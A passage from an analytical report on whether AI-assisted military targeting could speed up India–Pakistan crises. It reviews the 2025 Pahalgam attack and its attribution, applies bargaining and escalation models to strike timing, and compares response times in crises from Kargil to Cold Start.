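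A fairly peaceable leader of country A, with a cost of 9, fights only if the chance of being attacked is above 87.5 per cent. This leader stays out if B retaliates after 70 per cent of provocations, but fights if retaliation is certain. Automatic retaliation therefore lets an extremist draw in leaders who would otherwise have stayed out.

Retaliation could also prevent attacks if it is certain to follow them. A sponsor that controls its proxy would then have good reason not to order an attack, and to lock up anyone who might act without orders. The group may hold back if it expects to lose its camps. Automatic retaliation should therefore deter attacks when a cautious sponsor makes the decision, but it may encourage them when a group that wants a war makes it.

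In either case, a fast reply also leaves the sponsor less time to show good faith by arresting people, and investigators less time to discover that a claim of responsibility was false. According to Dawn, the UN team that monitors sanctions on Al-Qaeda and Islamic State warned in July 2025 that relations in the region were fragile and that terrorist groups might exploit this. Baliga and Sjöström's reasoning supports that concern, because when tension is already high, a provocation is more likely to serve an extremist's aims, even if the extremist cannot tell how the leaders will react.

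### Who carried out the Pahalgam attack

The Resistance Front, a militant group that emerged in Kashmir in 2019, claimed the attack on the day it happened and published a photograph of the site. It repeated the claim the next day and retracted it on 26 April, according to the UN report that ThePrint quotes. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba.

Ministers seem to have settled on retaliation almost at once. *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, August 2026) reports that Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, later recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi hearing the news during a visit to Saudi Arabia and immediately saying that India would have to respond. Doval's account suits a government that likes to look resolute, but Clary, writing in the month of the strikes, also found that Indians were debating the form and scale of an attack, not whether to make one.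 On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs how the two countries share their rivers. The Wire reported that India had not yet officially named any group and spoke only of "cross-border linkages".

On the morning of the strikes, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that investigators had traced the attackers' communications to Pakistan and that known Lashkar accounts had reposted the Resistance Front's claim. He released no intercepts. Pakistan denied any part in the attack and had offered to join a neutral investigation. In Clary's judgment, there was little published evidence linking Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments believed India anyway, because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. Such a record is some evidence of who sponsors a group, but it cannot establish who approved a particular attack.

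In July 2025 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that the UN monitoring team had recognised the Resistance Front as a Lashkar proxy. The Wire checked his statement against the team's report and found that the team had relayed three conflicting opinions from unnamed member states without endorsing any of them. One state said the attack could not have happened without Lashkar's support. Another considered the two groups the same. A third rejected both views and called Lashkar defunct.

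India's own investigation took much longer than its decision to strike:

| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | India suspends the Indus Waters Treaty | 1 |
| 7 May 2025 | India strikes nine sites | 15 |
| July 2025 | Indian forces kill three alleged gunmen | about 90 |
| 15 December 2025 | Investigators file a charge sheet of 1,597 pages | 237 |
| 6 July 2026 | Investigators charge Lashkar's founder, Hafiz Saeed | 440 |

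The December charge sheet names the three dead gunmen, two arrested men and an alleged handler in Pakistan, Sajid Jatt. It also charges Lashkar and the Resistance Front as organisations, according to IANS's *NIA names LeT founder Hafiz Saeed in supplementary chargesheet* (2026). The Pioneer's *NIA charges Hafiz Saeed for Pahalgam terror attack* reports that the prosecution relies on digital records, forensic tests, informants and captured weapons and communication devices. A court in Jammu has since issued a warrant for Saeed and is preparing to try him in his absence, according to India TV News' *Hafiz Saeed to face 'trial in absentia' in Pahalgam attack case* (2026).

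The charge sheet makes a detailed case against Lashkar, though no defence lawyer has yet tested it. In July 2026, fourteen months after India had punished Pakistan, investigators said they were still examining the Pakistani state's role. Faster targeting software would not have produced the charge sheet any sooner, but it could have allowed India to strike with even less of the evidence in hand.

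### India's policy since May 2025

On 12 May 2025, two days after the fighting stopped, Modi announced that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". He added that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Indian officials had already told reporters that India would treat a future attack as an act of war.

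If India applied Modi's rule literally, ministers would only have to identify the group, without working out what Pakistan's leaders knew. That could speed up political decisions more than any software could, because sponsorship is the hardest of the three questions to answer.

The policy faced a serious test six months later, on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Two days later the cabinet called it a terrorist incident and blamed "anti-national forces", without naming Pakistan. Police linked the suspects, several of them doctors working in India, to Jaish-e-Muhammad, the group whose Bahawalpur base India had bombed in May. The policy as stated would have allowed a strike on Pakistan, but India did not launch one.

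There are several plausible reasons. The main suspects were Indian citizens, and some investigators thought the bomb went off by accident as police closed in. The losses of May were also recent, and Clary had predicted that they would make both countries more cautious for a while. One case does not show how India would respond to another massacre of tourists. But ministers evidently still decide each time, and the phrase "on its own terms" leaves them free to do nothing. Retaliation is therefore less automatic than the announcement suggested, and a militant group hoping to start a war cannot rely on it.

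### Pakistan's accusations against India

Pakistan in turn accuses India of backing separatists in Balochistan, its largest and poorest province, and the Pakistani Taliban, who fight the state mainly in the north-west. India denies both charges. Pakistan's best-known evidence is the case of Kulbhushan Jadhav, a former Indian naval officer whom it arrested in 2016 and convicted of spying. India says that Pakistani agents abducted him from Iran.

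There is better public evidence that the Pakistani Taliban gets help from Afghanistan. Dawn reports that the UN team found the authorities in Kabul give the group a "permissive environment". Pakistan carried out air strikes in Afghanistan in October 2025. The next month, a day after the Delhi explosion, a suicide bomber killed 12 people outside a court in Islamabad. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif blamed militants backed by India, yet Pakistan did not strike India. Afghanistan has no nuclear weapons and hardly any air force, which probably helps explain the difference.

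The most recent dispute concerns Reko Diq, a large copper and gold mine in Balochistan that the Canadian company Barrick runs. Gunmen stormed it late on 4 December 2026 and took hostages. Al-Monitor's *Eight civilians killed in Pakistan mine attack, including three foreigners* (2026) reports that eight civilians died, including an Australian and two South Africans, along with seven attackers and a soldier. The Balochistan Liberation Front claimed responsibility, according to Arab News' *Attacks on Balochistan mines threaten jobs, foreign investment, officials warn* (2026).

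Less than two days later Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, said he was "100 per cent certain" that India's foreign intelligence agency had planned the attack. *RAW directly involved in planning Reko Diq attack, says Naqvi* (Zaigham Naqvi, 2026) reports that he cited intercepted conversations, the identity of the dead and the circumstances of the attack. He also asked how an Indian television channel had obtained exclusive footage 100 minutes after the shooting began, when "even the BLA had not uploaded" it.

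The intercepts could be important, but outsiders cannot assess them unless Pakistan publishes them. The argument from the footage is weak, because militants who want publicity have good reason to send a video straight to a channel in a hostile country. The Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA) is also a different group from the one that claimed the attack. According to *India rejects Pakistan’s attempts to link mine attack to Indian proxies* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, repeated the charge against India without offering evidence. The New Indian Express' *‘Poorly orchestrated gimmicks’* (2026) reports that India called the allegations baseless.

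Pakistani leaders warned that the whole world would see what came next (Daily Pakistan, *What Comes after Reko Diq Attack will be seen by Entire World*, 2026). News reports up to 7 December describe no strike on India. But a minister who is completely certain within two days has already completed the political step that usually takes longest, so AI could shorten a larger share of any remaining delay.

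### American strikes on Iran's proxies in 2024

The United States has already used AI to help choose targets among another state's proxies. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and Washington blamed Iran-backed militias. On 2 February American aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's image-recognition software had helped narrow down the targets, and that people checked its output at every step. Her command had also tested a program that recommended weapons and drew up attack plans, and found it often did worse than people.

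Maven helped locate targets, but it was not the basis for deciding whom to blame. President Joe Biden held Iran responsible because it supplied the weapons, which is a lower standard than showing that it had ordered the attack. He chose not to strike Iran itself.

Iran used the five days to put pressure on the militias. On 30 January Kataib Hezbollah, one of the militias under suspicion, announced that it was suspending its attacks on American forces. Reuters later reported that an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani, had gone to Baghdad to tell the militias to stop. The United States struck anyway, and attacks on its troops in Iraq and Syria almost stopped for some weeks. Since Iran's pressure and the air strikes came within days of each other, it is hard to tell which had more effect. Still, the episode suggests that a sponsor with partial control can restrain its proxies if it has a few days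 to do so.

Much of the rest does not apply to South Asia. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the militias had bases in other countries, so the United States could hit them without striking Iranian territory. Muridke and Bahawalpur are inside Pakistan, so India cannot bomb a group there without also attacking the nuclear-armed state it accuses of sponsoring the group.

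## What bargaining theory says about time

When India bombs a militant base in Pakistani Punjab, it also starts bargaining with Pakistan's government. India wants Pakistan to restrain armed groups, Pakistan wants India to stop bombing, and both want to avoid a long war. Political scientists did not design their mathematical models of such contests with AI in mind, but the models help identify when a faster strike or reply would change the result.

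In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments fight when war harms both sides and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose that states A and B are disputing something worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A can expect a share p, and the two sides suffer losses from the fighting itself of c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A, and B would rather concede any share up to p + c_B than fight. If p is 0.5 and each side's losses are 0.1, every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

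In the simplest version, p is A's chance of winning everything. Leventoğlu and Tarar note in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) that p can equally stand for the division that fighting would produce, which fits a limited conflict better.

Fearon finds two good explanations of why governments fight anyway. They may hide what they know about their own strength or resolve, so each misjudges what the other will accept. Or they may find a fair settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Speed can affect both problems, as well as the risk that a limited war escalates out of control.

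### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other's promise.

Two states are in the same position if whoever attacks first does much better. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share of the settlement is at least p_f − c_A. B will keep it only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B. Some share satisfies both conditions only if

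p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

In other words, the advantage of going first must not exceed the combined cost of fighting. Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| | Small advantage | Large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance if it strikes first (p_f) | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| A's chance if it strikes second (p_s) | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| Gap between them | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Cost of war to each side | 0.1 | 0.1 |
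| Least that A will accept | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Most that B will concede | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Can a bargain hold? | Yes | No |

With the large advantage, both states would still be better off with an even split than with a war in which they attacked at the same time. But each could do even better by attacking without warning, so neither can trust the split to last.

Faster targeting does not necessarily widen the gap. Suppose India's chance of winning is 0.55 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.45 if Pakistan does (p_s). New software raises both by 0.1 because it finds Pakistani guns as quickly after a Pakistani attack as before one. India can then expect a better settlement but has no more reason to strike first. The gap grows if the first strike destroys what the victim needs to fight back, such as radars, data links or launchers parked in the open. If a Pakistani attack would disable the Indian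 system, p_f rises to 0.65 while p_s stays at 0.45. The gap is then 0.2, the most that costs of 0.1 for each side can offset.

So it matters a great deal whether the software and its sensors would survive an attack. Automated air defence, such as India's Akashteer, should reduce the advantage of striking first because it helps whichever side is attacked first. Mobile launchers should reduce it too, until the rival learns to find them. The advantage also depends on the target. Bombing a training camp hardly reduces Pakistan's ability to shoot back, so a race to strike first makes sense only once the targets are air defences, air bases or missile units.

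Costs of 0.1, or a tenth of what is at stake, are low and might fit a few days of air strikes. If leaders expected a war to cost each side more than half of what was at stake, the combined costs would exceed 1. No first-strike advantage could outweigh them, because the gap between a side's chances of winning if it strikes first and if it strikes second cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war would cost each side far more than half. The advantage of striking first is therefore most dangerous when leaders expect the fight to stay small, or when they believe a first strike would spare them most of the cost.

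New weapons may also reduce the losses and expense of attacking. Fearon shows that this narrows the range of acceptable settlements. Unlike a large first-strike advantage, it cannot eliminate the range as long as war still involves some loss or expense. New weapons could also make total victory or total defeat more likely and stalemate less so. Governments that care most about survival may then find war less attractive and settle more readily.

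History suggests that first-strike advantages seldom cause a war by themselves. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but Fearon finds none who thought this alone made war unavoidable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon argues that the advantage left fewer settlements that could hold, so a few signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war. AI targeting probably works the same way. If the software alone made an attack worthwhile, India and Pakistan would be tempted to attack on ordinary days, not just after a massacre.

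Commanders may also worry about how afraid the other side is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such worries, held by both sides, could make a small chance of attack grow. Fearon doubts that this would happen between two rational governments if neither wanted to attack unprovoked, because they could settle their fears by talking. He also cites an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that fear does not spiral this way between rational rivals. But leaders with ten minutes to decide may not reason that well, and may not have time to talk.

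A related problem can build up over months or years if India's targeting is improving quickly. India cannot commit itself to demanding no more once it is stronger, so Pakistan may prefer to fight before that happens. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantage as one of several problems in which large, rapid shifts in power cause bargains to break down. Such shifts may become quicker because an army can update software faster than it can buy aircraft. They would also be harder to see, so a rival might miss a real shift or react to an imagined one.

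### Offers, delay and hidden information

Governments can also fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose India expects a war to give it 0.7 of what is at stake, while Pakistan thinks India would get only 0.45. If fighting would cost each side 0.1, India will not accept less than 0.6 and Pakistan will not concede more than 0.55. If better intelligence moves the two estimates to 0.6 and 0.5, both would prefer any settlement between 0.5 and 0.6 to war. This is the best theoretical case for AI in a crisis, because software that helps each side judge the other correctly would make agreement easier.

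However, the software is a military secret. Japan had a similar problem before it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Japanese leaders knew from good intelligence and recent army reforms that their chances were better than the Russians believed. The Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. Pakistan likewise has little reason to believe India's claim of 94 per cent accuracy, and India could hardly prove it without revealing which signals it intercepts. Each country may therefore become more confident in its own system without learning much about the other's.

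If announcements are not credible, offers may reveal more. In many older models, one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar point out that real crises often go through several rounds of bargaining. In 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded all of the French Congo, then settled for much less without fighting.

The model has a satisfied state, which benefits from the status quo, and a dissatisfied state, which would rather fight than live with it. After a massacre, India might be the dissatisfied state. The satisfied state does not know how bad war would be for its rival, and it may risk a low offer. The dissatisfied state can then accept, attack, or wait one round and make a counteroffer.

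In one of their numerical examples the status quo is worth 0.1 to the dissatisfied state in each round, and war is worth 0.3. The best settlement it could get in the next round is worth 0.7. Let δ be its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the future. Waiting is at least as good as war if

0.1(1 − δ) + 0.7δ ≥ 0.3

which means that δ must be at least one third. How large δ is depends on the length of a round. Suppose, again for illustration, that each day of waiting takes 10 per cent off the value a leader puts on what follows. If a counteroffer takes ten days, δ is 0.35 and the leader waits. If it takes eleven days, δ falls to 0.31 and the leader attacks.

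Delay is useful in this model because it lets the two sides exchange offers. Long gaps between offers are harmful, and Leventoğlu and Tarar advise mediators to shorten the time between rounds. Two days of quick messages would therefore do more for peace than two weeks without a proposal.

Their results also suggest that a state can be ready to strike without undermining negotiations. They adapted an earlier model by Powell, in which the dissatisfied state could go to war only in rounds when its rival made the offer. When they let it attack in any round, it gained bargaining power, which gave it a reason to make a counteroffer instead of fighting. Software that keeps a strike ready at an hour's notice could similarly give an Indian cabinet a reason to keep negotiating, because the cabinet would lose little by hearing one more proposal.

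Leaders may still be too impatient to wait. Leventoğlu and Tarar mention leaders who expect to lose office soon and those whose rival is using the time to mobilise or find allies. In May 2025, Pakistan reportedly emptied likely targets while India waited to strike. Dong (2025), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations*, adds that governments cannot always tell deliberate stalling from unavoidable delay. A state would want to attack a rival that is stalling to gain strength, but wait if the rival is merely slow. Faster targeting might make India more tolerant of delay, because India could find a launcher again after Pakistan had moved it. But it also gives Pakistan more reason to keep its launchers moving, which could look to India like preparation for an attack.

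War remains a possible outcome of Leventoğlu and Tarar's model at every level of patience. They argue that the peaceful outcomes are more plausible when the dissatisfied state is patient, but this is a judgement about how leaders would behave, not a proof. The uncertainty in their model is also about the cost of war, while secret targeting software creates uncertainty about military capability. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, study uncertainty about capability and find that wars can last a long time even when the two sides make frequent offers.

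### Learning while fighting

Once shooting starts, the fighting provides information. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which two sides take turns making offers and fight one battle each time an offer fails. Offers reveal more than battles, even though they are easy to manipulate, because a weak state would lose too much by continuing to refuse. Battles are hard to fake, but luck affects them. If both sides are patient, a weak opponent accepts the first offer, while a moderately strong one makes an acceptable counteroffer a round later. A very strong opponent first proves its strength by making a demand it knows its rival will reject, and then settles.

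In Leventoğlu and Tarar's peaceful outcomes, patient states wait for a better offer, whereas in Slantchev's model they keep fighting to learn. Whether they wait or fight depends largely on what the two sides are unsure about. Talks can reveal how much a government minds the losses of war, but it may take a battle to find out whose missiles work.

Suppose that a commander thinks the enemy equally likely to be weak, losing 70 per cent of engagements, or strong, losing 30 per cent. After one victory the commander should put the chance of a weak enemy at 70 per cent, and after three in a row at 93 per cent. The commander can learn as much from three engagements in one morning as from three spread over three weeks, provided that someone establishes who won. Establishing who won an air battle may take days, and both governments may claim victory in the meantime. If each new strike goes out before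 leaders have understood the last one, striking faster increases the destruction, but leaders learn little more about the enemy's strength.

Slantchev also finds that a side gets better terms if it has just won a battle, which helps explain why armies often scramble for an advantage shortly before an armistice. A shorter targeting cycle would make it easier to fit in one more strike while diplomats are deciding when a ceasefire will begin.

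### Risk that neither side controls

Leaders in these bargaining models decide whether to fight, but a nuclear war could also begin without such a decision. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that this danger is part of what makes limited war frightening. A government cannot easily convince a rival that it would destroy itself over a border dispute, but it can start a small war that might get out of hand through a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misread move. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

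In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker needs time to understand and comply, and the car may crash first. Governments also need time to notice the danger, decide to back down and get the order to their own forces, and the risk continues until then.

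Small risks add up over repeated exchanges. Suppose each exchange (a strike and the reply to it) carries a 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear disaster, though nobody knows the real figure. If the risk is the same each time and the exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n exchanges is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for 16 exchanges and 27 per cent for 160.

Whether a shorter exchange interval raises the total depends on what makes leaders stop:

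| | 4 exchanges a day | 40 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting stops after four days | 16 exchanges, 3% risk | 160 exchanges, 27% risk |
| Fighting stops after 16 exchanges | four days, 3% risk | under ten hours, 3% risk |

If the fighting continues until diplomats agree on terms, a faster war involves more strikes, because foreign ministers still need the same number of days to make calls, fly to the region and negotiate. Speed mainly makes the war shorter when the fighting ends after a certain number of strikes. This can happen because each leader has a fixed number of targets in mind, wants to strike last once and then stop, or runs short of missiles.

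Real crises probably combine the two. A government may plan to stop after one round and then find that its rival insists on another. A faster tempo would also leave less time to check each strike, so the risk per exchange might rise above 0.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, even 16 exchanges carry a combined risk of 15 per cent.

The tenfold increase in the table, from four exchanges a day to forty, is extreme. It cuts the interval between exchanges from six hours to 36 minutes. Software could prepare strikes that fast, but no cabinet could meet before each one. Ministers would have to authorise a series of replies in advance, and the political decision cycle would then no longer slow the exchanges.

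Schelling sometimes described the risk of escalation as a chance per day or per month. Crews tire, forces stay on alert and false alarms accumulate regardless of how many missiles either side fires. If most of the danger comes from time spent at war, a short, violent conflict could be safer than a long, slow one.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, builds a model on that idea. Let n be the rate at which a war turns nuclear and r the rate at which it ends by conventional means. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n / (n + r), and its expected length is 1 / (n + r). With n at 0.1 per cent a day and r at 20 per cent a day, the war lasts about five days on average and carries a 0.5 per cent nuclear risk. AI could change the figures in several ways:

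- If it only helps to end the fighting sooner, and r doubles, the nuclear risk falls to about 0.25 per cent.
- If it speeds up everything tenfold, the risk stays at 0.5 per cent and the war lasts half a day.
- If it makes accidents ten times as frequent and does nothing to end the war, the risk rises to almost 5 per cent.

If everything speeds up equally, the effect is the same as if the war's end depended on the number of strikes rather than on elapsed time. The danger arises when strikes and mistakes speed up but the means of ending the war do not.

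In Schram's model, r is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched, because neither can win quickly. If India and Pakistan acquired equally good software, their wars might therefore become more intense without getting shorter. The model covers only disputes in which neither side would choose to use nuclear weapons. This is a serious limitation for South Asia, because Pakistan reserves the right to use them against a conventional attack. A swift Indian victory, which is safe in the model, could lead Pakistan to launch. Schram leaves it to future research whether rapid decision-making itself raises the risk.

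### Whether more risk deters

A government should be less willing to start a crisis when war is more dangerous. Suppose that it gains 1 by starting a crisis and loses X if the crisis ends in disaster. In Schelling's calculation, the risk deters it if the chance of disaster is above 1 / (1 + X), which is 5 per cent if the loss is 19 times the gain. A crisis with 16 exchanges and a 3 per cent risk of disaster would not deter this government. If faster fighting raised those figures to 160 exchanges and a 27 per cent risk, the government would not start the crisis.

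The higher risk deters only those who expect it and can control their own side. A militant group that wants a war would not be deterred. Schelling recommended threatening a moderate risk of war, instead of certain war, when a rival might be unable to control its "puppets or satellites". If the threat fails because the rival cannot stop them, there is still a good chance of avoiding disaster. Automatic, high-speed replies would greatly reduce that chance.

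Any fall in the number of crises would also have to offset the higher risk in each one. If the risk per crisis rises from 3 to 27 per cent, the number of crises must fall by almost nine-tenths to keep the total risk the same.

Schram finds that extra nuclear risk can weaken deterrence. It makes attacking less attractive, but it also makes resisting less attractive, which a challenger may exploit. Extra risk is more likely to strengthen deterrence when both sides value the stake highly, and to weaken it when both value the stake little. Kashmir as a whole matters a great deal to both countries. Whether India retaliates for one raid may matter less, so a higher risk could lead India to hold back, much as Kapur thought it did before 2005.

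Governments can also choose how much force to use. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) models a trade-off in which more force improves the chance of winning the local fight but makes the crisis more likely to get out of control. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the stronger resolve. AI could weaken that restraint if it appeared to offer more power at the same risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that conventional threats against a nuclear rival can work if the challenger has an option that succeeds militarily while staying below the level of escalation it wants to avoid. A government that wrongly believed its software had given it such an option would use more force than it should.

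### What to look for in real crises

The three mechanisms lead to different expectations about how India and Pakistan behave:

| Mechanism | What crises should look like if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First-strike advantage | Early strikes on radars, air bases and missile units; forces that disperse or fire early for fear of losing their weapons | Opening strikes on camps after a long and public build-up |
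| Learning | Less violence when the two sides trade offers before the first strike; fighting that ends soon after its results become clear | Long pauses that prevent escalation although nobody makes an offer |
| Accumulated risk | More near misses and wrong targets as the number of exchanges grows | Serious mistakes that are just as common in crises with few exchanges |

If leaders stop after a certain amount of time, crises with quicker replies should last about as long as slower ones but include more strikes. If they stop after a certain number of strikes, crises with quicker replies should include about as many strikes but end sooner.

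The absence of nuclear war is harder to learn from. As Schelling remarked, surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. India and Pakistan have been through six crises since 1999. If each crisis had carried a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all six would have been 83 per cent. At 27 per cent each, it would still have been about one in seven.

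## How fast India and Pakistan responded, 1999 to 2019

The five India–Pakistan crises between 1999 and 2019 came before May 2025, when India first acknowledged using AI in targeting. They therefore provide a baseline for how long leaders took to respond when people did nearly all the work of finding targets.

Sood (2026) gives a detailed chronology from the Indian side, and Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, give one from the Pakistani side. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser in 2021–22. Days in the table are counted from the event that triggered each crisis.

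| Crisis | Trigger | India's first use of force | Pakistan's reply | How it ended | Limits each side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Patrols find intruders from 3 May | Ground operation on 15 May (12 days), air strikes on 26 May (23 days) | No separate reply, as its troops were already fighting | Pakistan withdraws; fighting ends on 26 July | Indian aircraft stay on their side of the Line of Control; Pakistan denies using its army |
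| Mobilisation, 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament, 13 December 2001; attack at Kaluchak, 14 May 2002 | None, apart from artillery fire | Immediate counter-mobilisation | Pakistan promises to curb militants; India pulls troops back in October 2002 | No ground or air attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Attack begins on 26 November | None | None | Arrests in Pakistan; senior officers talk on 28 December (32 days) | No large mobilisation |
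| Uri, 2016 | Attack on an army camp, 18 September | Raids on the night of 28–29 September (11 days) | None acknowledged | India declares the operation over; Pakistan denies it happened | Shallow raids on militant launch pads |
| Pulwama and Balakot, 2019 | Car bomb, 14 February | Air strike on 26 February (12 days) | Next morning, 27 February (about 1 day) | Pakistan returns a captured pilot on 1 March | India avoids military targets; Pakistan says it missed on purpose |
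| May 2025 | Massacre at Pahalgam, 22 April | Strikes on 7 May (15 days) | Air combat the same night, large missile attack on 10 May (3 days) | Ceasefire on 10 May | India's first strikes avoid military sites; aircraft stay in their own airspace |

The sources disagree about a few dates. Sood says the Mumbai attack began on 28 November, but *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) and most other accounts give the 26th. Yusuf and Zeb say India announced the Uri raids three days after they took place, while Sood says it announced them a few hours after the soldiers returned. Sood's version fits the Indian briefing better.

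India waited 11 days to strike after the Uri attack in 2016, 12 after Pulwama in 2019 and 15 after Pahalgam in 2025, so its political decisions did not get faster. Pakistan's replies to the strikes did. There was no acknowledged reply in 2016, but Pakistan replied in about a day in 2019 and within a few hours in 2025.

These intervals also suggest that the two countries do not race to strike first. In 2016 and 2019, India gave Pakistan more than a week's warning and then attacked sites it linked to militants, not radars or air bases.

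### Kargil and the cost of late detection

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control and occupied heights overlooking the road from Srinagar to Leh, which India uses to supply troops facing China. According to Sood, Pakistan had begun preparing before the previous winter. India's official inquiry, the Kargil Review Committee (2000), found that the intrusion was a "complete and total surprise" to the government and the army.

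Local shepherds noticed the intruders first, according to Deccan Herald's *21 years of Kargil Vijay Diwas*. An Indian patrol disappeared on 5 May, and four days later shelling destroyed an ammunition dump. The Week (2026) reports that even then, officers told their troops for a long time that they faced a minor intrusion by "a few rats". The first Indian assaults met machine-gun, mortar and artillery fire.

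Ministers were also cautious about using air power. According to USI of India, a military think tank in Delhi, the army asked for attack helicopters on 8 May and the government refused because it feared escalation. The Cabinet Committee on Security, the small group of ministers who decide on war, first met about Kargil on 25 May (Frontline 1999). It approved air strikes that day, on condition that no aircraft crossed the Line of Control (Pandey 2024), and the air force attacked on the 26th. India had spent about three weeks discovering the scale of the problem and hesitating over it, then took one day to launch the strikes.

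Kargil is therefore the strongest example in this record of why faster surveillance would help. If India had been photographing the heights regularly, software that compares images could have flagged the new positions weeks earlier, when there were fewer men to remove. The software would have been less help in proving who sent them. That proof came from a telephone call between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of staff in Islamabad. Indian intelligence intercepted the call on the night of 26 May, after the bombing had begun.

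In the 1999 Kargil war, India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control even after losing a helicopter and two jets. On 3 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help, and President Bill Clinton told him to withdraw. The war lasted 74 days and caused more than a thousand casualties on each side, according to *Airpower at 18,000’* (Lambeth, 2012).

### The slow mobilisation of 2001–02

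Five gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001. The next day, India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and demanded that Pakistan shut down both that group and Jaish-e-Muhammad. On 18 December, India began its largest mobilisation since 1971.

Most of the Indian army's offensive power lay in three "strike corps", large armoured formations based far from the border. They took nearly three weeks to reach it, according to Ladwig's *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy* (2008). Pakistan's units had a shorter distance to travel and were in position first.

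The delay also gave other governments time to act. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan and wanted Pakistani troops on the Afghan border, not the Indian one. American officials advised Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, on what to say in a televised speech, and asked India to wait for it. On 12 January 2002 he promised to act against any Pakistani involved in terrorism. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser during the crisis, told Stolar for *To the Brink* (2008) that ministers had decided to cross the border but postponed the attack because of the speech.

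Many Indian officers concluded that India would have gone to war if its army had mobilised faster. The dates only partly support this. Ladwig writes that Musharraf had already spoken by the time the strike corps arrived, but a deployment of nearly three weeks from 18 December would have ended around 7 January, five days before the speech. A senior officer in Punjab told Stolar that his forces were "100% prepared" by 6 January and expected to attack on the 11th, but Sood says that India's reserve formations needed more than a month. If the officer in Punjab was right, at least part of the army was ready for most of a week while ministers waited.

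India's leaders may not have wanted a war at all. Mishra said that India took every opportunity to postpone one, but also that it had been about to launch an all-out war. Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, told Stolar that there was no risk of a full-scale war. Both men were close to the decisions, and Stolar warns that they may have misremembered events or been less than candid.

The second half of the crisis is a better test of whether slow preparation held India back. On 14 May 2002 militants attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu, and killed more than 30 people, including soldiers' wives and children. This time the army was already at the border. India's defence secretary said in an interview published in early June that it could strike at three hours' notice, but ministers still did not order an attack.

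But Pakistan had used the intervening months to prepare its defences, so an attack would also have achieved less. India's army chief, General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, later said that his objectives had been "more achievable in January" and became less so each month. The speed of preparation therefore mattered in 2002 mainly because it affected what an attack could accomplish.

Diplomats ended the second scare too. Musharraf gave another speech on 27 May, and on 6 June the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained Musharraf's promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. According to the Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Another Close Call in South Asia*, President George W. Bush, Russia's president and Britain's foreign secretary joined the effort. India withdrew its forces in October. By Sood's figures, the mobilisation had cost about $1.5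 billion and led to 798 casualties, although there was no war.

### Cold Start

In April 2004 the Indian army announced a plan for limited war, which became known as Cold Start, in direct response to the delay of 2001–02. Ladwig describes eight "integrated battle groups", each about the size of a division and combining tanks, infantry and artillery, with air support. Three to five groups would enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours of the order to mobilise. They would take strips of territory 50 to 80 kilometres deep to use in later negotiations, and stop there so that Pakistan would have no reason to use nuclear weapons.

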